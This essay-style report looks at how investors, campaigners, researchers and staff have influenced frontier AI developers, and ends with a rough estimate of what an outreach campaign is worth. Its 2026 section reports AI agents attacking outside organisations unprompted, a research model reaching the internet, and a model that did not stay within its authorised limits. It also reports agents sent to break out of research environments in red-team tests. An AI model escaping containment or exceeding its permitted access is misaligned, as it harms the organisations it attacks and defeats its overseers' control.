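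His role at Anthropic was larger. He had met Amodei through MIRI and had talked regularly with him and others at OpenAI. He had offered to fund safety research there but gave nothing. When he heard that Amodei was leaving to start a company, he contacted him immediately, and he later led its $124 million first round. Even then, though a developer that cared about safety seemed good to him, he also saw the new company as "proliferation", because another competitor might speed everyone up.

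Capital replacement helps explain his dilemma. At a replacement rate of 95%, an investor who puts in $50 million displaces $47.5 million that others would have invested and adds only $2.5 million to the company's funds. An investor in such a crowded round hardly speeds the company up but also has little influence. In a first round, when money is scarcer, the founders will listen to an investor, but if the replacement rate is only 50%, half the investor's money makes the company grow faster. Investors therefore tend to gain influence where their money does the most to accelerate development.

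Displacement also wears off as later investors buy in. By April 2023 Google had invested $300 million in Anthropic, more than twice the total raised in the first round. The main investor in the second round was FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, who gave heavily to causes that included AI safety. After FTX collapsed, its administrators sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, and the largest buyer was a company owned by Mubadala, Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund.

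In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Anthropic and the other AI companies he had funded did not sign. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Semafor that the company had a policy of not signing petitions. "Plan A failed," Tallinn said that April. He complained of people who worried in private but publicly avoided any step to address the problem.

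He thought he had achieved something. He still considered Anthropic the most careful of the companies and said it had delayed its chatbot, Claude, to work on safety. But he was not sure anyone should be building such systems, and he now wanted governments to limit the computing power developers may use to train a model.

Tallinn turned down a seat on Anthropic's board because it would have conflicted with his work for the Future of Life Institute. He argued for giving a seat to Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, whom he trusted to represent his worries. Tallinn had no direct part in Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos, and he told Manifold he does not think he can make a company do what it does not want to do.

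DeepMind and Anthropic would probably have found other money without Tallinn. DeepMind had investors before he joined. Anthropic's first backers also included the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, and one of them could have led the round. Tallinn's donations are harder to replace, because very few rich people were paying for work on AI risk in 2009. The Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter, might not exist without him. Yudkowsky's success with Tallinn therefore probably helped research and campaigning more than it changed either company.

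### Demis Hassabis and Peter Thiel

DeepMind got its first large investor, Peter Thiel, by deliberately approaching a stranger. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023) recounts how Hassabis approached Thiel at a party at Thiel's house. He knew that Thiel loved chess, so he talked about the tension between the bishop and the knight, which have the same nominal value but very different strengths, instead of pitching the company. He later said that he had prepared for the meeting for a year.

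Thiel invited Hassabis and his co-founders, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, to come back the next day, and later invested about $2.25 million. Hassabis recalled that Thiel made up his mind during the first pitch, although he had never invested outside the United States and believed that a big technology company could hardly grow outside Silicon Valley.

According to Cade Metz's *Genius Makers* (2021), Hassabis and Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit partly to get into the party, because Thiel invited speakers to his house. Yudkowsky's institute ran the conference, and Thiel supported it. Thiel did not know the two men, but the invitation gave them credibility that an email from an unknown address would not provide.

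Thiel changed his mind about London, not about the danger of AI. He was already giving money to Yudkowsky's institute, and Hassabis was offering him a share in a company that might become enormously valuable. The case therefore shows how much preparation a successful approach can take, but gives little evidence of whether an investor would forgo a profit if asked.

His investment in DeepMind probably made more difference than any later one, because few investors in 2010 would consider a company that said it wanted to build general AI. Hassabis might have found someone else in time, or pursued the same research at a university or a large company.

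### Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI

Musk's fear of AI came partly from Hassabis. According to Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023), the two met in 2012 through Thiel's investment firm. Hassabis suggested that AI was a danger to humanity that Musk had overlooked, and Musk invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work. When Google tried to buy the company, Musk looked for money to make a rival bid. He also spent an hour on a call urging Hassabis not to let Google's Larry Page control the future of AI, but Google still bought DeepMind.

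By then Musk and Page, once close friends, had quarrelled over whether it mattered if machines replaced people. Musk has said that OpenAI exists because of Page's attitude.

*OpenAI Email Archives* collects messages that later came out in Musk's lawsuit, including one that Altman sent him on 25 May 2015, while running the start-up investor Y Combinator. Altman wrote that almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", and Musk replied within two hours that it was probably worth a conversation. A month later Altman sent a plan for a research group whose technology would belong to a foundation. Five people, including Altman and Musk, would decide how to use the technology in doubtful cases, and Musk agreed to everything in the plan.

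Musk was already alarmed about AI, so Altman, an acquaintance, did not have to persuade him that it was dangerous. Altman gave him something ambitious to do about it, and they responded by building more AI.

Musk made the project larger. The founders had planned to raise $100 million, and he told them to announce $1 billion so that they would not look hopeless beside Google and Facebook. He promised to cover whatever others did not provide and offered to call anyone who hesitated to join. According to OpenAI, Musk eventually gave less than $45 million, and other donors gave more than $90 million.

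Going by those figures, OpenAI could have started without Musk's money, since the other donors nearly supplied the original $100 million by themselves. But some of them may have given because he did, and his name and the promised $1 billion helped to recruit researchers whom Google was trying to keep. Readers of the email archive disagree about how much depended on him. One thinks that history "turned on a knife edge" and that a better conversation between Musk and Page might have prevented the rivalry. Another suspects that Musk would have found another reason to build AI himself, because people like him want to do the most important thing and believe they can do it best.

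The archive also contains a warning that failed. In January 2016 someone whose name is redacted in the court papers told Musk that giving AI research away, as OpenAI planned to do, could increase the danger. The sender linked to an essay on the subject and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that the company could become less open as AI became more powerful, and that sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime. Musk replied "Yup" less than an hour after forwarding the email.

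That email got further than most cold emails do. The sender knew Musk well enough to get it read, and three other founders of the company received it the same morning. The argument was specific and cited a source, but it prompted a defence of the existing plan. OpenAI later stopped publishing much of its research, but Sutskever's reply suggests that the founders already expected to.

Musk's fear of DeepMind soon made him hurry. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", called for higher pay to attract the best researchers, and wanted a significant result within six to nine months. His co-founders Sutskever and Greg Brockman eventually told him that they, too, wanted to prevent Hassabis from creating a dictatorship with AI, so it would be a bad idea to choose a structure that allowed Musk to create one.

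In early 2018 Musk proposed taking control of OpenAI or merging it into Tesla, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The others refused, and he left the board. He founded xAI, another frontier developer, in 2023.

The following year Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, accusing them of turning a charity into a business and enriching themselves. "I was a fool," he told the court (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). OpenAI's lawyers replied that he had wanted a for-profit company himself and had sued only after starting a competitor. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict. Musk complained that the court had never ruled on the merits and said he would appeal (CBS News, *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*).

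The verdict therefore does not settle whether OpenAI broke its promises to him. Either way, a founder gave about $38 million because he feared AI, and within three years he had lost all influence over the company.

### The founding of Anthropic

Amodei did not need an outsider to convince him that AI could be dangerous. He had co-written a well-known paper on accidents in AI systems in 2016, while at Google, and then led much of OpenAI's research on large language models. According to Semafor's sources, he and his colleagues left OpenAI partly because they thought it was not focused enough on safety.

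In November 2024 Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and that people who disagreed should leave with colleagues they trusted and carry out their own. In Hirschman's terms, he had tried voice and then chosen exit. He and his colleagues knew OpenAI's leaders, saw them every day and understood the technology, but still could not get what they wanted. A stranger without these advantages is unlikely to do better by email.

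Their departure also shows why leaders have to take worried staff seriously. Tallinn believes that many heads of AI companies sincerely fear extinction, but that they also say so to keep the respect of good researchers, who understand that AI could get out of hand and think less of a leader who dismisses the danger. He thinks the enormous pay Mark Zuckerberg offered researchers is some evidence that dismissing the danger makes hiring more expensive. If he is right, decades of argument among researchers have influenced executives through the people they need to hire.

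If Amodei's group had stayed, OpenAI would have kept some of its strongest advocates of caution, and there might have been one fewer frontier developer. But the group might have left later anyway, as several other senior safety researchers did after similar disagreements.

### Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio

In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who had done most to create modern AI, said publicly that they had changed their minds about its dangers. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them for work on neural networks, examined much the same evidence and remained unconvinced.

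Hinton announced in May 2023 that he had left Google. He told The New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He told MIT Technology Review that for decades he had assumed that making neural networks more like the brain would make them better. He then noticed that GPT-4 knew far more than any person, although it had many fewer connections than a human brain, which suggested that its method of learning might be better than ours. Thousands of copies of a digital model can also each learn something different and share it instantly, which people cannot do.

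Hinton did not sign the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, because he did not want to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had resigned. Someone who judged his views by his reply to an outreach letter that winter would have underestimated how worried he was.

Bengio did sign the letter. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that he had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could come within a few years or decades. He has said that ChatGPT changed his mind, and that thinking about his young grandson's future turned an intellectual worry into an emotional one. He told the BBC that he felt "lost" over his life's work. On his blog he wrote that researchers find it hard to accept a conclusion that calls into question the value of their work.

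Both men already knew the argument. In 2019 Bengio had publicly recommended *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book about the risk of losing control of AI, but he did not change what he worked on until a chatbot led him to, less than four years later. Both men's accounts are consistent with what some forecasters said, that they would find demonstrations more persuasive than theory. The accounts also suggest that an argument can have no effect until events make it seem urgent, so a warning that gets no response is not necessarily wasted.

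Neither Hinton's conversion nor Bengio's changed a company much. Google released its Gemini models within a year of Hinton's departure. The two men influenced public debate and policy, and that influence depended on fame that very few recipients of a letter have. Bengio later led an international scientific report on AI safety and in 2025 founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to design AI without goals of its own. Tallinn is among its donors.

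### The charge that persuasion backfired

Some of the earliest people to warn about AI now suspect that their warnings made things worse. In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares mention people who said they feared Hassabis so much that they had no choice but to start their own frontier companies. In February 2023, Altman praised Yudkowsky on Twitter for getting many people interested in general AI, helping DeepMind find funding and being critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

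According to Tallinn, Hassabis had hoped to build a comfortable lead, then stop and use the time to make AI safe. That became impossible once people worried about AI's risks had helped to found OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, because researchers and ideas move between companies and nobody stays far ahead.

A warning that AI might kill everyone also implies that AI will be extraordinarily powerful. An ambitious reader may accept both claims and conclude that a responsible person, perhaps the reader, should build it first. In his May 2015 email, Altman considered whether anyone could stop AI, decided that nobody could, and then proposed a project of his own.

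Defenders of these companies reply that AI would have advanced without them, and that their worried founders joined a race that was already starting. Google had its own neural network group by 2011 and bought Hinton's small company in 2013. Facebook opened a laboratory later that year under LeCun, who was not acting out of fear. Google's researchers also invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

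The reply is convincing about whether powerful AI would have arrived, but less so about when. Google had capable chatbots before November 2022 and was in no hurry to release them. OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT that month alarmed Google's managers, who moved staff to competing products. This very likely made powerful AI arrive sooner, though nobody can say by how many months or years. The charge therefore applies more to OpenAI than to Anthropic, which entered a race that already had two serious competitors.

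Defenders also argue that careful companies improved the field. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger precautions to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within about eight months. Anthropic's delay of Claude is also evidence that a worried company can act differently, though ChatGPT still set off the rush a few months later.

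Even safety research can speed up development. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, showed how to train an AI from people's judgements of its behaviour, partly hoping to make AI do what people want. The same method later made ChatGPT pleasant enough to attract millions of users. Tallinn calls this kind of problem "sign uncertainty", and is more confident that his own work has effects than that those effects are good.

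Suppose, for illustration, that the new laboratories brought dangerous AI forward by one year, and that an extra year of preparation would have lowered the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points. To do more good than harm, the laboratories would have to reduce the risk by more than two points through better research and behaviour. Nobody has reliable estimates of either number, so people who know the history well still disagree about its overall effect.

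Someone persuaded today would find it harder to play Musk's role, because a frontier developer now needs tens of billions of dollars. But investors still back new laboratories that promise to be safer. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded one, Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion within months. Anyone who persuades an investor that AI is dangerous should therefore also explain why funding a more careful competitor may not help. An investor who hears only that AI will soon be immensely powerful could easily take that as a reason to invest.

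### The approaches that failed

These stories cannot show how often an approach succeeds, because journalists and biographers start with people who founded companies or gave away fortunes and work backwards to whoever influenced them. Nobody has counted how many approaches people have made, and the success rate depends on that number. If ten approaches had changed what an AI company did (a number invented for illustration), the success rate would be 10% out of 100 approaches but 0.1% out of 10,000.

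The few recorded failures are known for unusual reasons. The 2016 email to Musk became public because he sued his co-founders eight years later, and Musk's plea to Hassabis became public because Musk let a biographer follow him around. Both approaches came from people who could get the recipient's attention. Strangers who wrote to the same men in those years presumably did worse, but no lawsuit has made their letters public.

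The record also leaves out some successes. An investor who decided not to fund a laboratory because of an essay would have had no reason to say so, and a laboratory that never opened would have left nothing to document. Counting such cases would make persuasion look more useful and the charge that it backfires look weaker.

The people involved also simplify what happened. The person who pursued Thiel for a year remembers one clever remark about chess, and Tallinn remembers one writer. Tallinn was more careful when Manifold's interviewers asked him to explain his business success, and attributed much of it to having tried many things and to "selection effects".

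## What has led developers to pause or hold back models

From 2023 to 2025, outsiders publicly asked the frontier developers to stop training more powerful models, and none did. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training and held back at least one model. The argument about extinction had hardly changed, so something else must explain at least part of the difference.

### Appeals that stopped nothing

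In the best-known appeal, an open letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and asked governments to step in if developers would not agree. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. No developer paused, and Musk announced his AI company, xAI, that July.

Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had never expected it to stop the companies. He said many corporate leaders had privately told him they wanted a pause, but they were "trapped in this race to the bottom" and none could stop alone. He didn't name them, and executives have a reason to sound sympathetic when talking to a campaigner. If he read them correctly, the letter failed even though these leaders already agreed with it, so a more persuasive letter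 would have failed too.

Tegmark still called the letter a success because it had made worrying about AI respectable, and he pointed to hearings in the US Senate and a British summit on AI safety. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who signed, agreed in AIM's *No, the Infamous 6-Month AI Pause Letter Wasn't a Failure*. He said the signatories had known that a six-month pause was unrealistic and had proposed it to start a discussion. In the same article, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said that people who took the danger seriously had founded both OpenAI and Anthropic, but both companies had ended up racing. He therefore wanted a "pause button" that could stop all the companies at once without relying on their goodwill.

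In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) gives a different reason for not pausing in 2023, which is that nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so studying them for these dangers would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He wrote this three years later and may remember his reasons as tidier than they were. But by this account he saw little point in a pause even if everyone joined, so he was not one of the trapped executives Tegmark describes.

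In September 2025 campaigners tried hunger strikes. Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI, sat outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and called on the company to stop racing and to warn the public. A few days later Michael Trazzi began a strike outside Google DeepMind in London, and Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi made a much smaller demand, that Demis Hassabis publicly promise that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if the other major developers did the same. Trazzi ended his strike for health reasons after about a week, and Reichstadter ended his after about a month. Neither Hassabis nor Anthropic's Dario Amodei appears to have answered them in public.

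In January 2026 an interviewer at Davos asked Hassabis whether he would favour a pause if every other company and country joined in, and he said he thought so. This is close to what Trazzi had wanted but did not get from his hunger strike, though nothing connects the answer to the strike.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic held back

The table lists the main decisions of 2026 and mentions two stages of training. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, a model learns from an enormous amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well.

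| When | What the company held back | Stated reason | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic: general release of Mythos | The model was too good at attacking software | About four months |
| August | OpenAI: some reinforcement learning and its largest planned training run | Its agents had attacked another company's systems | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run |
| August | Anthropic: its riskier training environments | Its models had broken into outside systems during tests | Several weeks |
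| September | OpenAI: training of its most capable models | A research model had reached the internet | 11 days |
| September | OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits | No date given |
| November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | Security and alignment fell short of a new, higher standard | At least six weeks |

In 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that promise in February 2026, citing the race argument. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

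In the same month, Anthropic began holding back Mythos. It later gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. No outside campaign seems to have asked for this, and Tallinn had no direct part in it. In October, Amodei wrote that the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post. The company was therefore willing to give up some of its lead because of a danger it could demonstrate in one model, just after it had withdrawn a general promise. Delaying a release is also easier than delaying training, because Anthropic's researchers can keep using a model that the public cannot buy.

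In August, OpenAI and Anthropic paused only particular kinds of training, after AI agents had attacked real organisations during security tests. Fortune (2026) attributes the pauses partly to concern among the companies' own staff, but reports that both companies were also said to be working on more powerful models.

OpenAI's September pause went further, because it covered all training of the most capable models, but it lasted only 11 days. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments during the pause, then fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked.

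OpenAI had said it would restart only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and it says it met that condition. Outsiders could check only part of this claim. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told the groups it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

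OpenAI had commercial reasons for this pause, whether or not it thought extinction was likely. By October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any company in that position would worry about lawsuits and lost customers. It also had commercial reasons to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release after internal tests. Businesses would be unlikely to buy an agent that ignores the limits they set.

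### The employees' letter

On 28 July, days after OpenAI disclosed the most serious of the incidents, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers published a statement called Pacing the Frontier (2026). They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. By September the statement had more than 1,300 signatures.

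The letter's careful wording helps explain its support. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories asked for preparations to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. They avoided the word "pause" and did not spell out the danger of extinction, so an employee could sign without having decided how large the risk was. The request resembles the pause button Hendrycks wanted in 2023, and in 2026 it attracted people who could not have signed the earlier letter without condemning their own work.

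The signatories included company leaders such as Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* also names the chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence laboratory. The employees addressed their demand to the government, so their employers could agree without committing to anything themselves. Anthropic welcomed the statement. According to CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, OpenAI replied only that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Google said that it was committed to developing AI safely.

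OpenAI's position had changed by 12 September, when Sam Altman was saying that the industry needed to pace the frontier and that this had been a primary topic at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. His chief scientist's signature may have contributed to those discussions, but so may the incidents the same people had been dealing with all summer.

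Two outside non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the letter. They worked with people inside the companies who already wanted to speak, which is different from writing to a chief executive, and the effort produced over a thousand signatures.

### Amodei's essays and the replies

In his January essay, Amodei wrote that much stronger action might become necessary, but only with "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". In September he said he had been convinced because AI had been advancing far faster since roughly the summer, as it was helping to build its successors, and because OpenAI's agents had carried out attacks nobody had asked for. He feared that more capable agents with the same faults could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months.

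He proposed that each developer give outside evaluators the same continuing access that an employee has, that developers in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The other two depend on other developers and governments, so a company could support the whole plan and slow down very little.

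The other executives answered within days:

- Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too.
- Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither he nor Altman endorsed the whole plan.
- Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.
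- Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, ETV Bharat reported, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model of its own over safety and security.

A chief executive's support did not always change the company's behaviour. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's plans. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic also released a new Opus model ten days after the September essay and two more models ten days before its shares began trading.

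In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". But this time he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by then. Anthropic had also barred each new frontier model from working on more capable successors for 14 days, and Amodei wanted Congress to require every developer to do the same for 60 to 90 days. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models to safety and security and that more than 100 other employees would follow, though smaller research projects continued. A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence.

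A six-week delay is significant in a race this close. Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months (an assumed figure), the delay would use up half of it. The delay has much less effect on the overall pace of progress. METR, which Anthropic had invited to examine its internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A developer working at double speed that stopped for six weeks would still make as much progress in a year as it would have made in 92 weeks at the old pace (46 × 2).

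Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so nobody can confirm the delay. But in October, the company had already reported a delay of "more than a month" to protect the model from theft, in the risk section of its prospectus. A false statement there could bring legal penalties, which is a good reason to believe a delay took place. The prospectus also shows that the company made the decision before it went public and well before Amodei presented it as an example to others.

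The promise about evaluators is further from being kept. Anthropic had begun working with evaluators by November, but Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the developers have not given them access to everything an employee can see, partly to protect trade secrets. He still thinks the access they have given is useful. Campaigners who want to hold a company to its word could usefully ask about this commitment, because it is specific and already overdue.

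### How investors reacted

Some traders responded to the September essay before the weekend was over. Zhang (张), in *三巨头支持“放缓”、OpenAI推迟IPO！*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that on the trading platform Hyperliquid, assets linked to OpenAI fell 7% and those linked to Anthropic fell 2.8%. One technology investor predicted that AI shares would lose more than 10% on the Monday. Others suspected the companies were preparing investors for lower spending, reasoning that "we are slowing down for safety" sounds better than "we cannot afford this".

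Altman meanwhile called a stock market listing for OpenAI "ill-advised", according to Randall (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*. The pledges unsettled some start-ups that rely on the two companies' models, according to Hornstein in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*.

By November investors were worrying mainly about money. Anthropic's shares fell 9% on their second day of trading, and Weinberg attributes the mood to the industry's enormous spending on data centres in *Anthropic's record IPO fails to calm investor fears over AI spending boom*. The shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, when Amodei announced the delay, but this does not mean that investors liked it. Tech Trenches notes that MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close that day, so funds that track them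 had to buy the shares regardless of the news. Still, shareholders did not severely punish the six-week delay.

None of these accounts describes an investor who asked for a pause. The investors mostly found out when everyone else did.

### What best explains the change

Incidents and test results best fit the timing of the decisions. Five of the six decisions in the table followed something a model had done or shown it could do. The 2023 warnings and the hunger strikes made much the same argument without such evidence, and the companies carried on. Amodei had also said in January what kind of evidence would change his mind, so he did not simply invent his explanation in September.

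The incidents only partly explain why some developers paused or held back models, because every developer knew about them and not all reacted alike. Amodei remarked that the July attack was easy to dismiss, since it hurt nobody and did little economic damage. He took it as a warning about much more powerful systems because he had believed for a decade that AI might escape control. An executive without that belief could have treated it as an ordinary security failure and just fixed the fault. Years of argument probably prepared some people to see the incidents as more than software faults. Hinton and Bengio had also known the argument long before events made it seem urgent.

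Pressure from staff is the next best explanation. Fortune credits it in part, and the developers compete fiercely for researchers. In his November essay, Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz suspects that some recruits name the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, but the other companies receive the same message either way. Resignations can add to the pressure. Alberto thinks Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September with a public warning, did much to bring worry about AI into the mainstream just before Amodei's essay appeared.

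Governments did little to cause the pauses, and none is known to have ordered one. After the September essay, President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. Later that month, six technology companies signed a White House accord that supports outside scrutiny, but it is voluntary. Fear of future laws may have encouraged the companies to act first, but it doesn't easily explain why OpenAI stopped training on the same day one of its models got out.

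Competition mostly worked against the pauses and explains why they were short and partial. But being ahead in that competition may have made pausing possible for OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that did it. Alberto argues that by September they were so far ahead of everyone else that they could slow down, and Anthropic's February policy had made a significant lead a condition of pausing. On this view, a company in third place would be a poor one to ask to pause, however worried its chief executive was. The lead has to be large enough to survive the delay, though, and Google's releases that autumn suggest it was shrinking.

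No account of these decisions appears to credit an individual outsider with persuading a company. The evaluators at METR came closest. Amodei cites their investigation of the July attack when he describes how the agents behaved. They had spent years testing models, OpenAI and Anthropic both let them examine internal systems, and they brought findings that the companies' leaders did not already have. A private letter or conversation could have mattered without anyone mentioning it. But Amodei has written at length about why he changed course, and he attributes it to the faster progress of AI across the industry and the behavior of a rival's AI systems.

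## Estimating what an outreach campaign is worth

Suppose a campaigner writes 300 careful messages to investors and executives. The campaign's value depends on how many recipients reply, meet the sender and then act, and on how often those actions change what a company does. Researchers and campaigners have recorded some of these rates for other audiences, but nobody has measured the most important ones.

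### From 300 messages to two public steps

If investors answered warnings as often as they answered the start-up pitches in Gornall and Strebulaev's experiment, 4.3% of the messages would bring an interested reply. That is about 13 people. If half of them agree to a meeting, the sender meets about six. If a third of those then take a public step, such as signing a statement or openly asking a developer for outside testing, the campaign produces about two:

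300 × 4.3% × 1/2 × 1/3 ≈ 2.15.

Even if all three rates were exactly right, about 12% of such campaigns would produce no public step at all, simply through bad luck.

Only the 4.3% was measured on investors, and they were reading about a chance to make money. The half is a guess, probably a generous one. In the same experiment, investors proposed a call or meeting in reply to at most 0.7% of the emails, which would mean at most about two meetings from 300 messages. The founders had offered to send a document and hadn't asked for a call, so a sender who asks might do better. The third comes from British lawmakers, who can sign a statement about AI without losing money.

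Two more factors turn public steps into results. Let *d* be the chance that one public step leads a frontier developer to a decision it would not otherwise have made, such as delaying a model by a month. Let *u*, as before, be the chance that the change survives what others do. With *n* messages, a rate *i* of interested replies, a share *k* of those that become meetings and a share *p* of the people met who take a public step, the expected number of changed decisions is

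*E* = *n* × *i* × *k* × *p* × *d* × *u*.

### A hopeful and a sceptical version

The hopeful version below uses the rates above, with optimistic guesses for *d* and *u*. Every figure in the sceptical version is a guess.

| Factor | Hopeful | Sceptical | Basis of the hopeful figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message brings an interested reply (*i*) | 4.3% | 1% | Measured on start-up pitches in 2018 |
| Reply becomes a meeting (*k*) | 1 in 2 | 1 in 3 | Guess |
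| Person met takes a public step (*p*) | 1 in 3 | 1 in 10 | Borrowed from British lawmakers |
| Step changes a company's decision (*d*) | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 | Guess |
| Others do not cancel the change (*u*) | 50% | 5% | Guess |
| **Decisions changed by 300 messages** | **about 1 in 47** | **1 in 2 million** | |

The hopeful result is about 43,000 times the sceptical one. The first three factors account for a 21-fold difference and the last two for a 2,000-fold difference. The reply rate alone accounts for a factor of 4.3.

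Doubling either the reply rate or *d* would double the result. But a sender whose reply rate starts at 4.3% could raise it at most 23-fold, if everyone answered, and would be lucky to double it. Writing to a different person, or asking for something different, could change *d* a hundredfold. So an hour spent finding out who will negotiate a developer's next funding round is probably worth more than an hour spent on the subject line.

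The March 2023 letter provides a little evidence about *d*. If each of its more than 30,000 signatures had had even a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a pause, we would expect about three pauses, but there were none. Most of the signatories had no money in AI companies, so a large investor's action could matter much more. The sceptical 5% for *u* matches a capital replacement rate of 95%.

Even the hopeful version is limited by the number of people worth contacting. Assuming each message takes 20 minutes and each meeting takes three hours with preparation, a campaign takes about 120 hours. At one changed decision per 47 campaigns, each changed decision takes roughly 5,500 hours, or a little over three years of one person's work. Many people who fear extinction would consider that worth the time. But it would also take about 14,000 messages, and far fewer than 14,000 people have real influence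 over a frontier developer. The sender would run out of good recipients long before then, and *d* would fall with each additional recipient.

Professional campaigners face the same difficulty with their own estimates. ControlAI is a British non-profit that wants an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour estimate that ControlAI has about a 10% chance of winning such a ban with $50 million a year and about a 30% chance with $500 million. They say in a footnote that the probabilities come "mostly by gut feeling". Readers discussing the plan in *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* asked why the second figure was 30% and not 3% or 0.3%.

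The same footnote lists six things that have to go right, the last of them an international ban that either includes China or can deter it. For all six to have a 10% chance of happening, their chances must average about 68%, each given that the earlier ones have happened. If the average were 50%, the overall chance would be under 2%.

### Adding a term for harm

A meeting can also make things worse, for instance by prompting someone to fund a new laboratory. Let *b* be the chance that one meeting leads to something as harmful as a changed decision is helpful. With *M* meetings, the net result is

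*V* = *M* × (*p* × *d* × *u* − *b*).

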